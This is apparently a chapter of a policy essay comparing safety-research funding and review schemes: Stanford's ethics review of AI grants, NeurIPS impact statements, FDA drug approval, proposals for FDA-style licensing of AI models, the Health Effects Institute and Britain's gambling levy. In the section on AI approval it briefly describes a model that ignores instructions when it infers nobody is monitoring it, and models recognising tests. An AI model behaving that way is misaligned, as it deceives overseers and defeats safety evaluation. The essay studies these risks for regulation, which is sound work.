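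Congress appears never to have reserved a fixed share of federal spending on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, for safety research, although some specialists urged it in the late 2000s to set aside a tenth. The federal programme had cost almost $18 billion since 2001, including the request for 2012, while spending on environmental, health and safety research since 2005 came to nearly $650 million, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget*. That is just under 4%, but it understates the share because safety spending is counted only from 2005. Safety spending later rose. Around the time of the 2016 budget, the National Nanotechnology Initiative put it at 7% in dedicated funding, or more than 10% if related work in other programmes is included. Officials also had a commercial motive to fund this research, since the Congressional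 Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) lists safety concerns among the potential barriers to bringing products to market.

### How Stanford made AI grants conditional

At American universities, committees called institutional review boards check that a study will not mistreat its human participants, but under federal rules they are supposed to disregard the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. An AI project without human participants may get no ethical review. Debra Satz, a philosopher at Stanford, pointed out this gap in an email about a rejected grant application. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who had worked on the same application, turned her remark into a proposal, as he recalls in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*.

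Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020 with grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its founders tied the review to grants because researchers who can avoid a review board still need money. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues describe the procedure in *ESR* (2021).

Stanford's review starts with a statement, usually about a page long, that researchers attach to their grant application. They describe the project's risks to society as a whole, to particular groups within it, and to the rest of the world. They must then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their project's design follows them. The founders added this second part after early applicants named a danger and spent the rest of the statement arguing that it was unlikely.

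HAI judges the scientific merit of the applications as usual and forwards the ones it wants to fund. At least two academics read each of these, one from the project's own field and one from a different background, such as philosophy or sociology. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, but the applicants never see the score. The whole panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must reply before the review can end. The panel's chairs then email or meet with those applicants until the chairs are satisfied or give up. Finally, the chairs send HAI a recommendation, which can be against funding, but HAI makes the decision.

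One group of six professors wanted to build AI tutors and test them in schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would give schools a reason to replace teachers, and whose children would supply the data. It also pointed out that rewarding the system for keeping students enrolled could teach it to focus on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out. The professors committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher present, testing the system with diverse groups of students, and consulting experts on fairness in education throughout, and the panel approved the project.

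The panel settled for less from a team working on noninvasive ways to measure stress at work. The obvious risk was that employers or repressive governments would use the technology for surveillance. In its first statement, the team said little more than that it would take privacy seriously. Its reply covered protecting data during the study, but not what a company might later do with the invention. The panel eventually accepted the researchers' promise to explain the privacy features of their design in every paper, although employers could use the technology to monitor staff without reading those papers.

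### What the review changed

In its first year the ESR handled 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It required a reply from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects, and eventually supported every proposal. In 26 of the 35 seed projects, panelists raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned. This is probably the strongest evidence in the evaluation, because it is based on documents rather than opinions of the process.

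The founders also surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed projects, and 23 replied. Of the respondents, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their research. The estimate is rough because so few replied, and *Ethics and society review*, the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. All the respondents were willing to go through the process again, but 37% of those who had not needed to reply to the panel would do so only if HAI required it.

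Interviews with 16 of the researchers suggest that the "influence" was often fairly mild. Four could name a specific change to their project. One of these changes was large. An engineering team was considering making privacy its main research question, with smart buildings as just one application. Six others expected the review to shape work that had barely begun. Five saw no effect on their design, and one said the panel's comments came too late because the team had already collected its data.

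Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this evidence's weaknesses. They did not measure the researchers' attitudes or habits beforehand, so they cannot say what the review changed. A few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review, and the twelve project leaders who did not answer the survey may have been less enthusiastic. The study also had no comparison group of similar projects without a review, and people who have just received a grant through a process may be inclined to praise it. Most importantly, nobody followed the projects to see whether they did less harm.

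The review was also better at finding risks than at measuring them. One medical researcher wanted to know how big the problems were and whether the benefits outweighed them, but got little help with either question. Risk mapping includes estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be, so the ESR does only the first part of it, which is identifying risks.

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). ESR staff found a risk of bias in 80% of HAI projects, of deliberate misuse in 61% and of worsening inequality in 60%. These figures are based on what applicants and panelists wrote about, so they show which dangers academics look for more than which ones are likely to happen.

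In one of the later cases, a team building a program to predict whether new chemicals are toxic read the examples in the ESR's instructions and realised that somebody could use the program to design poisons. The team offered to publicise the program's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers then consulted officials, companies and other scientists, and found the existing guidance inadequate. They went back to the ESR, which began to develop its own framework for handling the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

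None of this seems to have slowed AI research much. The grant programme has to allow extra time for the review, but 25 of the 35 seed projects in the first year needed no further exchange. The founders answer the charge that the process threatens academic freedom by saying that researchers who dislike it can look for money elsewhere. A panel with more power could cause longer delays. At least one member of the first panel wanted to veto several projects, but some of the engineers interviewed feared that a veto would stop people from studying the questions that most needed attention.

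The founders are concerned about scale. David Magnus, a bioethicist among them, said that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals was quite different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. The National Science Foundation, a major US government funder of research, may face this problem. The CHIPS and Science Act directs the agency to include ethical, social, safety and security considerations in its grant reviews, and in 2024 the agency asked for advice on how to do so, according to UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024). Stanford's group recommended adding one or two suitable reviewers to the existing panels, which would take less time than building a separate process.

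### NeurIPS asked when the research was over

In 2020, the year Stanford began its review, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried to reach far more researchers with a much lighter rule. Everyone who submitted a paper had to add a "broader impact" statement about its possible good and bad effects on society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that the organisers gave limited guidance, some of it for theoretical papers whose authors foresaw no effect on society.

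*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected 1,898 statements written under the rule for that conference, more than ten times the number of proposals that the ESR reviewed in its first five years. But researchers wrote these statements after they had chosen their data, built their models and run their experiments. They could describe a danger or perhaps hold back some code, but they could no longer design the project differently. Stanford's applicants could still change their designs, apart from the team that had collected its data early. NeurIPS authors also had no panel to question them over several rounds, so vague statements could go unrevised.

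NeurIPS changed its approach the following year by introducing a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and the effects of the work on society, which Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) welcomed as a template for other researchers. It also adopted ethics guidelines that could affect whether a paper was accepted. In 2021 the conference accepted several papers only on certain conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, screened 190 papers in 2023 after reviewers had flagged ethical concerns. These conferences moved from asking every author for an essay towards closer scrutiny of a few papers, which gives the review more force, although it still takes place after the experiments.

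Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, recommended that the leaders of research groups review possible consequences earlier, and pointed out that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review. A frontier developer can release a model without submitting a paper to a conference, and it doesn't need a university grant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a similar review to something their researchers compete for, such as permission to hire. At a frontier developer the natural choice would be compute, but the managers who judged each project would work for the company that wanted the model. ELSI's advisers were in a similar position, because they depended on the institute that wanted the genome sequenced.

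## Drug makers, who must pay to test their own products

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must test it at its own expense, first on animals and then on people. It may not sell the drug until a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has examined the results and approved it. Neither the ELSI researchers nor Stanford's ethics panel had comparable power to stop a project.

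*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this "approval regulation", in which the regulator makes a firm run tests and then uses the data to decide whether the firm may go on. Companies follow the FDA's rules on how to run a trial because a badly run trial will not get them approval. Most of the cost comes from the experiments and very little from the agency's decision.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

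A company first tests a promising molecule in the laboratory and on animals, mainly to learn whether it is poisonous and at what dose. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA those results and a plan for the human trials. The agency can change or stop the trials at any point. The figures below are rough and vary considerably between diseases.

| Stage | What the company does | Usual length | Share of drugs that go on |
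|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Looks for toxicity and a safe starting dose | Several years | Very few |
| Phase I | Gives the drug to some 20 to 100 people, mostly healthy | Up to a year or so | A half to two thirds |
| Phase II | Tests safety and effect on up to a few hundred patients | Around two years | Under a third |
| Phase III | Repeats this on hundreds or thousands of patients | One to four years | Somewhat over half |
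| FDA review | Submits all its data and answers questions | Six or ten months, by the agency's targets | About nine in ten |

Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Many of the others fail because they do not work well enough, so drug makers spend a good part of their testing money on evidence of benefit rather than of safety. Most proposals for AI cover only evidence of safety.

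Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people. A side effect that affects 1 in 2,000 would still harm 1,000 people if two million took the drug. The FDA therefore often asks for further studies after approval, collects reports of bad reactions, and can change a drug's label or take it off the market.

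Companies are much less diligent about these later studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on the drugs the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments, or 31%. The drugs were already on sale by then, and a company had little to gain from a study that could only hurt its product.

### What the testing costs

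*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) puts the average cost of developing a new drug between 2000 and 2018 at $172.7 million, counting only the money spent on the drug itself. Including the drugs that failed triples the figure to $515.8 million. Adding the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, brings it to $879.3 million, about five times the spending on the successful drug alone.

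Delay adds to the cost of a drug even when no experiments are running. *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs* uses a cost of capital of 10.5% a year. At that rate, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as about $271 million at approval.

Other estimates run from about $700 million to $2.8 billion. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) estimate a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*. The mean is higher because a few very expensive drugs pull it up. Estimates also differ because companies rarely publish what they spend on a single drug, so researchers work from different data. One team found usable figures for only 63 of the 355 drugs approved from 2009 to 2018, mostly from small and mid-sized firms, and calculated a median of $985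 million. Another used confidential data from ten large companies and calculated a mean of about $2.8 billion. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, which compares the two, suggests that large developers may have costlier trials and that the second team assumed more failures.

One complaint about compulsory testing is that it favours big companies. Mulcahy and colleagues found that twenty firms carried out 80.8% of trial activity in 2019, and that their average cost for each month a patient spent in a trial was 27.4% lower than other firms'. Large firms might run trials more cheaply even without regulation, but a rule that makes every firm run large trials presumably makes that advantage worth more.

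### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

American drug makers have had to submit evidence of safety since 1938. The year before, a company had sold a liquid medicine for sore throats after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, recounts that the medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Under the 1938 law, the FDA had at most 180 days to object to a new drug. If it did not object, the company could start selling the drug.

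From 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings at which witnesses complained that companies charged high prices for new drugs that hardly worked and promoted them with exaggerated claims. His reforms might have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe took for morning sickness and that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. The drug never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. But the manufacturer had given it to American doctors for experimental use, and *Certified Safe* cites 17 affected births.

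In 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Companies also had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug, whereas before they could start selling it if the agency missed its deadline to act. The amendments also gave the FDA control over human trials, which had been only lightly regulated when doctors were giving patients thalidomide.

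The new law addressed the disaster only loosely. Kelsey had held thalidomide back under the old law, and proving that a sedative works doesn't show whether it harms a fetus. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank critical of the FDA, points out that the agency was still reviewing thalidomide when the harm came to light and might well have approved it. It quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the 1962 rules would not have kept the drug out. Common laboratory rats and mice are fairly resistant to thalidomide's effects on the fetus, so a company could have done the usual animal tests in good faith and found no harm.

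### Fewer new drugs

The best-known attempt to measure the cost of the amendments is *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman. Peltzman found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out whether the law was responsible, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so Peltzman blamed the law for the whole gap of about 25.

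A comparison with Britain supports the same conclusion. American companies introduced 13% more new drugs than British companies in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971. Peltzman estimated that patients lost much more by having fewer effective drugs than they saved by buying fewer useless ones. By his estimate, the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases.

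The size of the effect is uncertain. The model rests on 15 annual observations, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model attributes that earlier fall to market conditions, but if it is wrong about that, the law may be less responsible for what followed. The article also leaves out drug safety, which Peltzman treated in a longer study, so the "tax" does not cover all the law's costs and benefits.

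By the mid-1970s critics said that regulation was slowing the development of new medicines and that American patients got them late, a problem they called the "drug lag". According to the Cato Institute, developing a drug cost an estimated $24 million by 1976, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. Policymakers had given attempts to measure these losses an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to another Cato Institute essay, published in 1977.

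A more recent example is the rapid approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, which *Peltzman Revisited* credits with unprecedented net benefits. It shows that a regulator can approve products faster without giving up testing. The vaccine makers still ran trials with tens of thousands of participants, but they saved time by overlapping the phases and manufacturing doses before approval, while governments carried much of the financial risk.

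The harm that the rules have prevented is much harder to count, because a dangerous drug that fails in phase II never reaches the public. Thalidomide, with 17 affected births in the United States and thousands in Europe, gives some idea of how much harm one refusal can prevent, but it was an extreme case and the refusal came before the 1962 law. Better evidence comes from what happened when the FDA had to work to deadlines.

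### Fees and deadlines

In 1992 Congress, the FDA and the drug industry agreed that companies would pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and that the FDA would aim to finish 90% of its reviews on time. The deadline was 12 months for standard drugs, later cut to 10, and six months for drugs that promised a significant improvement. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent reviewing new drugs.

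Reviewers adapted to the deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. Two months after the deadline, the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. The agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets too often, but it had less reason to hurry once a review was late.

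In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had a serious safety problem, against 3% of other drugs. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the figures. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Another official, Douglas Throckmorton, said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported.

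Carpenter admitted some errors, accused the FDA of others, and published corrected figures of 15% and 5%, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The correction weakened the result but did not eliminate it. Only 88 of the 314 drugs in the revised data were approved just before a deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority", so the two sides were probably counting different things.

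The 2012 study covered more years and accounted for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the experience of the company. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a "black box", the FDA's most serious label warning, and 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. The second figure is less certain because withdrawals are rare. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers ran short of time for the last tasks, such as agreeing on warnings and plans for managing risk. Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take reviewers up to the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may still do more good than harm if patients get useful drugs sooner. The FDA began to follow the deadlines less strictly in 2008.

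If the link is causal, the final weeks of a review prevent some harm. An AI regulator would face even more pressure to hurry, because a frontier model can be out of date before a ten-month review ends.

### Proposals to approve AI models like drugs

Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the October 2023 call for a one-third safety share, proposed an FDA-style approval system for AI in an interview released on 6 October 2026. He said that a drug company has to convince the FDA before selling anything, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that requirement, according to ITHome's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that the idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators that Hinton attended. Hinton does not expect AI development to stop, but he wants developers to prove that a model is safe before release instead of leaving the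 public to find out afterwards, as happens today.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already suggested an agency like the FDA to Congress in 2023, and *Certified Safe* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the public supporters of approval regulation. The case for it is partly about incentives. Large technology companies can budget for fines, as AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues, but a drug company cannot pay its way around a refusal to let it sell. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies always have more products on the way, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA.

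*Certified Safe* proposes a detailed scheme, though one modeled mainly on aircraft certification. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of compute would need permission before training, and would have to describe the model, its expected abilities and its security. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. The developer would then run the experiments. If the regulator accepted the results, it would state how the developer may release the model and what the developer must monitor afterwards.

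Other proposals focus on how safe a model must be. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that the regulator set a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of disaster and that the developer show its activities stay below it. A lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. Their illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons or for losing control of an AI system, 1 in 10,000 for a major threat from misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The idea comes mainly from fields such as nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years.

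The reactor rule limits risk per unit of time, and the AI thresholds would need to do the same. If a regulator applied a limit of 1 in 100,000 to each model separately and approved a hundred models, the public would face a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000. It would be even harder to show that a model meets the threshold at all. By the same statistics as in a drug trial, a tester would need about 300,000 independent attempts without one failure to be 95% confident that failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000. Even then, the result would cover only the kind of attempt the tester made, and a real attacker would look for a different kind.

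Wasil and colleagues therefore want evidence beyond test results, including evidence about how the model works internally and how the developer trained it. In one test they suggest, a developer gets two models that give identical answers, one that follows instructions and one that ignores them when it infers that nobody is monitoring it. The developer has to tell them apart using only their internal workings. Wasil and colleagues also want proof of good security, a healthy safety culture and emergency plans. A regulator could learn a lot from this evidence, but it would be judging the quality of an argument, and a figure such as 1 in 100,000 would suggest more precision than anybody has.

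Opponents object to the power that approval gives officials. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made an early case against licensing in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. In July 2026 the Cato Institute warned that companies would capture such a regulator, or that politicians would use it to punish firms they disliked, which is a particular worry when the products generate speech. It still preferred the FDA's process to the White House's approach at the time, because drug companies know the criteria, receive reasons for decisions and can appeal. The government had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its newest models without publishing a standard for what would make them safe.

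### How a model differs from a molecule

The FDA approves a particular molecule, and the pill that a patient swallows five years later contains the same one. Suppose a regulator approves Heron, the imaginary bug-fixing model, in March. In April the developer trains it further, and in May a hospital connects it to software that lets it log in to other machines. By June it is hard to say whether the Heron in use is still the product that passed. Requiring a new approval for every change would halt updates, including those that repair safety faults, but ignoring changes would make the first approval worth little. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes also make it harder to learn from accidents, because reports about differently modified models may not be comparable, whereas doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took the same drug.

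Drug trials also depend on endpoints, the outcomes that researchers decide in advance to measure. Doctors know that many drugs strain the liver, and they know how to detect the damage and how bad it can get. Nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong with a general-purpose AI model, or knows how likely each problem is. But drug regulators started with much less knowledge than they have now, and Carpenter and Ezell expect that better tests could eventually make approval more workable for AI.

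Better tests will not remove some differences between drugs and AI models. An AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. People in a drug trial also agree to the risk, and most of the harm from a bad drug falls on those who take it, but Heron's victims could be patients in a hospital that never used it. A developer can release a model to a few customers before everybody else, much as drug companies move from phase I to phase III, and this may be the most useful part of the system to copy. But a small release shows little about the risk of a rare attack by a skilled criminal, and it may not stay small if the model can spread or leak.

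Approval before sale would also come too late to prevent some of the danger. Unlike a failed drug that is never sold, an unreleased model can do damage if somebody steals it or if the company's own staff use it. *Certified Safe* names unauthorised use inside the company among the main obstacles to its scheme, which is one reason it would require permission before training.

Enforcement would then depend on noticing what companies do in private. Drug regulators get help from doctors, who decide what to prescribe, and from insurers, who decide what to pay for. AI has few such gatekeepers, but frontier training needs so many chips that data-centre operators can often detect it. They would be less likely to notice if a company trained a model with permission and quietly started using it before testing was finished, so *Certified Safe* also proposes stronger protection for employees who report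 violations.

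## Industry levies that pay independent bodies to study harm

Firms that pay a levy don't control the research it funds, unlike drug companies, which run the trials of their own products. An independent body chooses the questions and the researchers, and can publish unwelcome answers. That independence removes the most obvious ways to bias a study, but the researchers may still depend on the industry for data and, if the payments are voluntary, for next year's budget.

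### Carmakers and the Health Effects Institute

In 1977 the Clean Air Act began to require vehicle companies to test the health effects of their exhaust. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on bad terms, and each produced studies to defend its own position. The head of the EPA and the industry's chief executives wanted a better arrangement, and in 1980 they launched the non-profit Health Effects Institute (HEI), as its president recounted in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022).

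The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has typically received half of its core funding from the EPA and half from vehicle and engine makers. No law sets the companies' contributions, so they are not strictly a levy, but the companies' legal duty to test gave them a reason to pay.

The EPA and the industry sponsors must agree on HEI's board, but the board appoints two committees of scientists without the sponsors' approval. The Research Committee chooses studies through competitions, and a separate Review Committee examines the results. Sponsors can say which subjects matter to them when HEI writes its five-year research plan, but they take no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies.

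Researchers must report every analysis they ran, including those that found nothing, and HEI publishes the report with a commentary by the Review Committee. HEI takes no position on policy. According to Greenbaum, the board worried that if HEI endorsed a rule, people would read its later findings as a defence of that rule.

The mix of sponsors probably protects HEI as much as the committees do. Evidence that exhaust is deadly costs carmakers money, and evidence that it is harmless would embarrass the EPA, so each has a reason to check that HEI isn't favouring the other. That balance has recently weakened, because the EPA's grant for HEI's air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million, according to the *HEI Annual Report 2025*. The EPA still gave more than industry overall, because it more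 than doubled its funding for HEI's separate energy research, to $5.1 million.

### The Six Cities dispute

HEI's best-known test came from a study it had not funded. In 1993, Harvard researchers who had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years reported that people in the most polluted of six American cities were 26% more likely to die during the study than people in the least polluted. They linked the deaths to fine particles, which are small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. A larger study, using American Cancer Society data on about 552,000 adults, found a 17% difference between the most and least polluted cities.

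In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these studies to set its first limits on fine particles. The agency expected compliance to cost $6 billion to $8 billion, but industry spokesmen talked of hundreds of billions. The Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012) recounts that an industry-backed group sent protesters in white lab coats to Capitol Hill to demand Harvard's raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality. Its researchers also expected opponents to search the records for anything they could attack.

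Harvard and the American Cancer Society then asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis. HEI's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Krewski's team audited a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) reports a 28% increase in deaths for the six cities, compared with 26% in the original, and an 18% increase for the larger study, compared with 17%.

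The team also tested other explanations by adding information that the original researchers had left out, such as marital status and physical activity, and by accounting for changes in smoking habits over time. The link between particles and deaths remained, but it was substantially weaker in the six cities once the team allowed for the general fall in pollution during the study. It was also weaker in the larger data set when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, which suggested that particles were not the only harmful pollutant. The reviewers added that no single study of this kind could prove cause and effect.

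Carmakers helped to fund the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which confirmed evidence for regulations the car industry had fought, and this is good evidence that they did not control its findings. It is weaker evidence that HEI was independent of the EPA, because the findings were broadly what the EPA wanted.

The EPA set its limits in 1997 without waiting for the reanalysis, which took three years. HEI did not settle the argument over access either. John Graham, a critic of the EPA's approach who had worked at Harvard, welcomed the decision to give HEI the data but was still calling for their public release 15 years later.

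### Britain's gambling levy

British gambling companies used to choose how much they contributed each year to research, prevention or treatment. Their licences required a contribution, but the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, had no power to set the amount. Contributions varied widely and many operators did not pay their fair share, according to the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024). The government also found that trust in the research and services was damaged by a perception that the industry influenced where the money went.

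A compulsory levy replaced these payments in April 2025. Most operators pay a percentage of their previous year's gross gambling yield, which is what they keep from customers' stakes after paying out winnings. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* sets out the rates.

| Activity | Levy rate |
|---|---|
| Most online gambling; gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
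| Racecourse bookmakers, bingo halls and adult gaming centres | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and gaming machine suppliers | 0.1% |

Society lotteries pay 0.1% on a different basis, and the National Lottery is exempt. The Gambling Commission collects the money and ministers decide how to divide it. Half goes to the National Health Service in England and to Scottish and Welsh bodies for treatment. A public health office in England and the Scottish and Welsh governments spend another 30% on prevention. The remaining 20% goes to research, most of it through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public research funder. The UK government has promised that the industry will have no say over this spending.

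The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than the £90 million to £100 million the government had expected. UKRI's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* puts the research share for 2025–26 at £22.1 million. By May 2026 the money had funded 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence, 19 research partnerships and a national centre led by four universities. In November the public health office provisionally awarded £39.7 million over two years to 40 charities and community groups (Evans, 2026, *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*).

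It is too early to say whether any of this has reduced harm, and the first formal review is not due until 2030. The levy has not visibly slowed the industry's growth. Gambling yield rose 4.4% to £17.46 billion in the year the levy began (Dawson (2026), in *Britain’s gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026*), and operators paid about 0.7% of it into the fund. The payments are also far smaller than the cost of harmful gambling to the economy, which UKRI, citing a conservative estimate, puts at £1.4 billion a year.

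In September 2026, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* called for a much stronger measure than the levy, a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising. It said governments had been "far too passive" about the spread of such advertising online. The committee expected a ban to shrink the industry, which nobody expects the levy to do.

### Who chooses the questions

Even the new research money drew complaints about industry influence. UKRI's first call for a research centre required applicants to partner with organisations outside universities, and the list of possible partners included "industry". UKRI revised the details seven times and said it would allow contact with gambling companies only for limited periods and purposes, and only where the research needed it. Will Prochaska, who campaigns against gambling advertising, also objected to the research themes. He told Times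 Higher Education (*Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy*, 2025) that the industry had always been comfortable with studies of what was wrong with individual gamblers, but less so with studies of its own products and advertisements. UKRI replied that it would fund both kinds.

In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer mounted, American cigarette makers promised in newspaper advertisements to pay for research on smoking and health. The body they founded, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, had a board of outside scientists and gave grants to respected universities. But much of the money went into the general biology of cancer and other possible causes of disease, and company lawyers picked some of the projects. The industry could cite this research as a sign that whether smoking caused disease was still an open question. The council closed only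 after a legal settlement with American states in 1998.

On paper, the tobacco council had some of the same protections as HEI, including outside scientists who judged applications. But none of its sponsors wanted findings unwelcome to the industry, and the companies had no duty to pay for the studies most likely to hurt them. An AI fund could fail in the same way without anybody falsifying a result. For example, it might support dozens of sound projects on how students misuse chatbots and none on whether a developer's newest model can break into a hospital's computer network.

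### A fund to pay AI evaluators

Many of the organisations that test AI models are small, and some depend on fees from the developers whose models they test. An evaluator that writes a harsh report may lose the customer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, a client that also paid it millions in consulting fees.

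One proposal would have the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The fund would select and pay the evaluators, so a developer could no longer choose a lenient one or threaten to drop a strict one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would bring the first members together and supply the initial money. Payment would be voluntary at first, which is closer to Britain's old system for funding work on gambling harm than to its current levy. A California initiative proposed an annual charge instead.

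Koivula and Tlaie estimate that 0.05% of capital spending would come to between $10 million and $50 million a year for each company, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Spending has since risen above that range. Early in 2026, Meta forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $175 billion to $185 billion, and Amazon about $200 billion. At 0.05%, Meta would pay roughly $58 million to $68 million, Alphabet about $90 million and Amazon about $100 million.

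Those figures are upper limits, because the totals include Amazon's warehouses and data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers. If half of Alphabet's spending counted as general-purpose AI, its contribution would be about $45 million, back within the original range. The fund would need a rule for how much of a data centre's cost to count when it both trains models and stores a bank's records, and companies would have an incentive to argue for a small AI share.

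Capital spending is also a poor measure for developers that rent their chips. When a cloud company builds a data centre and Anthropic pays to use it, the capital spending appears mainly in the cloud company's accounts. At its second-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends about $22 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, and 0.05% of that would be $11 million. A charge on compute, whether owned or rented, would be fairer, as long as the fund did not charge both the cloud company and the developer for the same chips.

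Even $11 million from one developer would be large by current standards. The four founders of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic donors set up an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million in total. One of its grants helped the non-profit SecureBio build a test of whether AI models could assist with dangerous work on viruses (Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*). The fund's latest round, announced in December 2025, gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).

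The AI Safety Fund has also become less independent of the companies. The independent Meridian Institute ran it at first, but announced in June 2025 that the institute was closing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum, the companies' own association, has managed the money directly since then and plans to spend what remains on narrowly defined projects. There is no sign that this has distorted a grant, but a similar arrangement led the public to lose trust in Britain's voluntary gambling payments.

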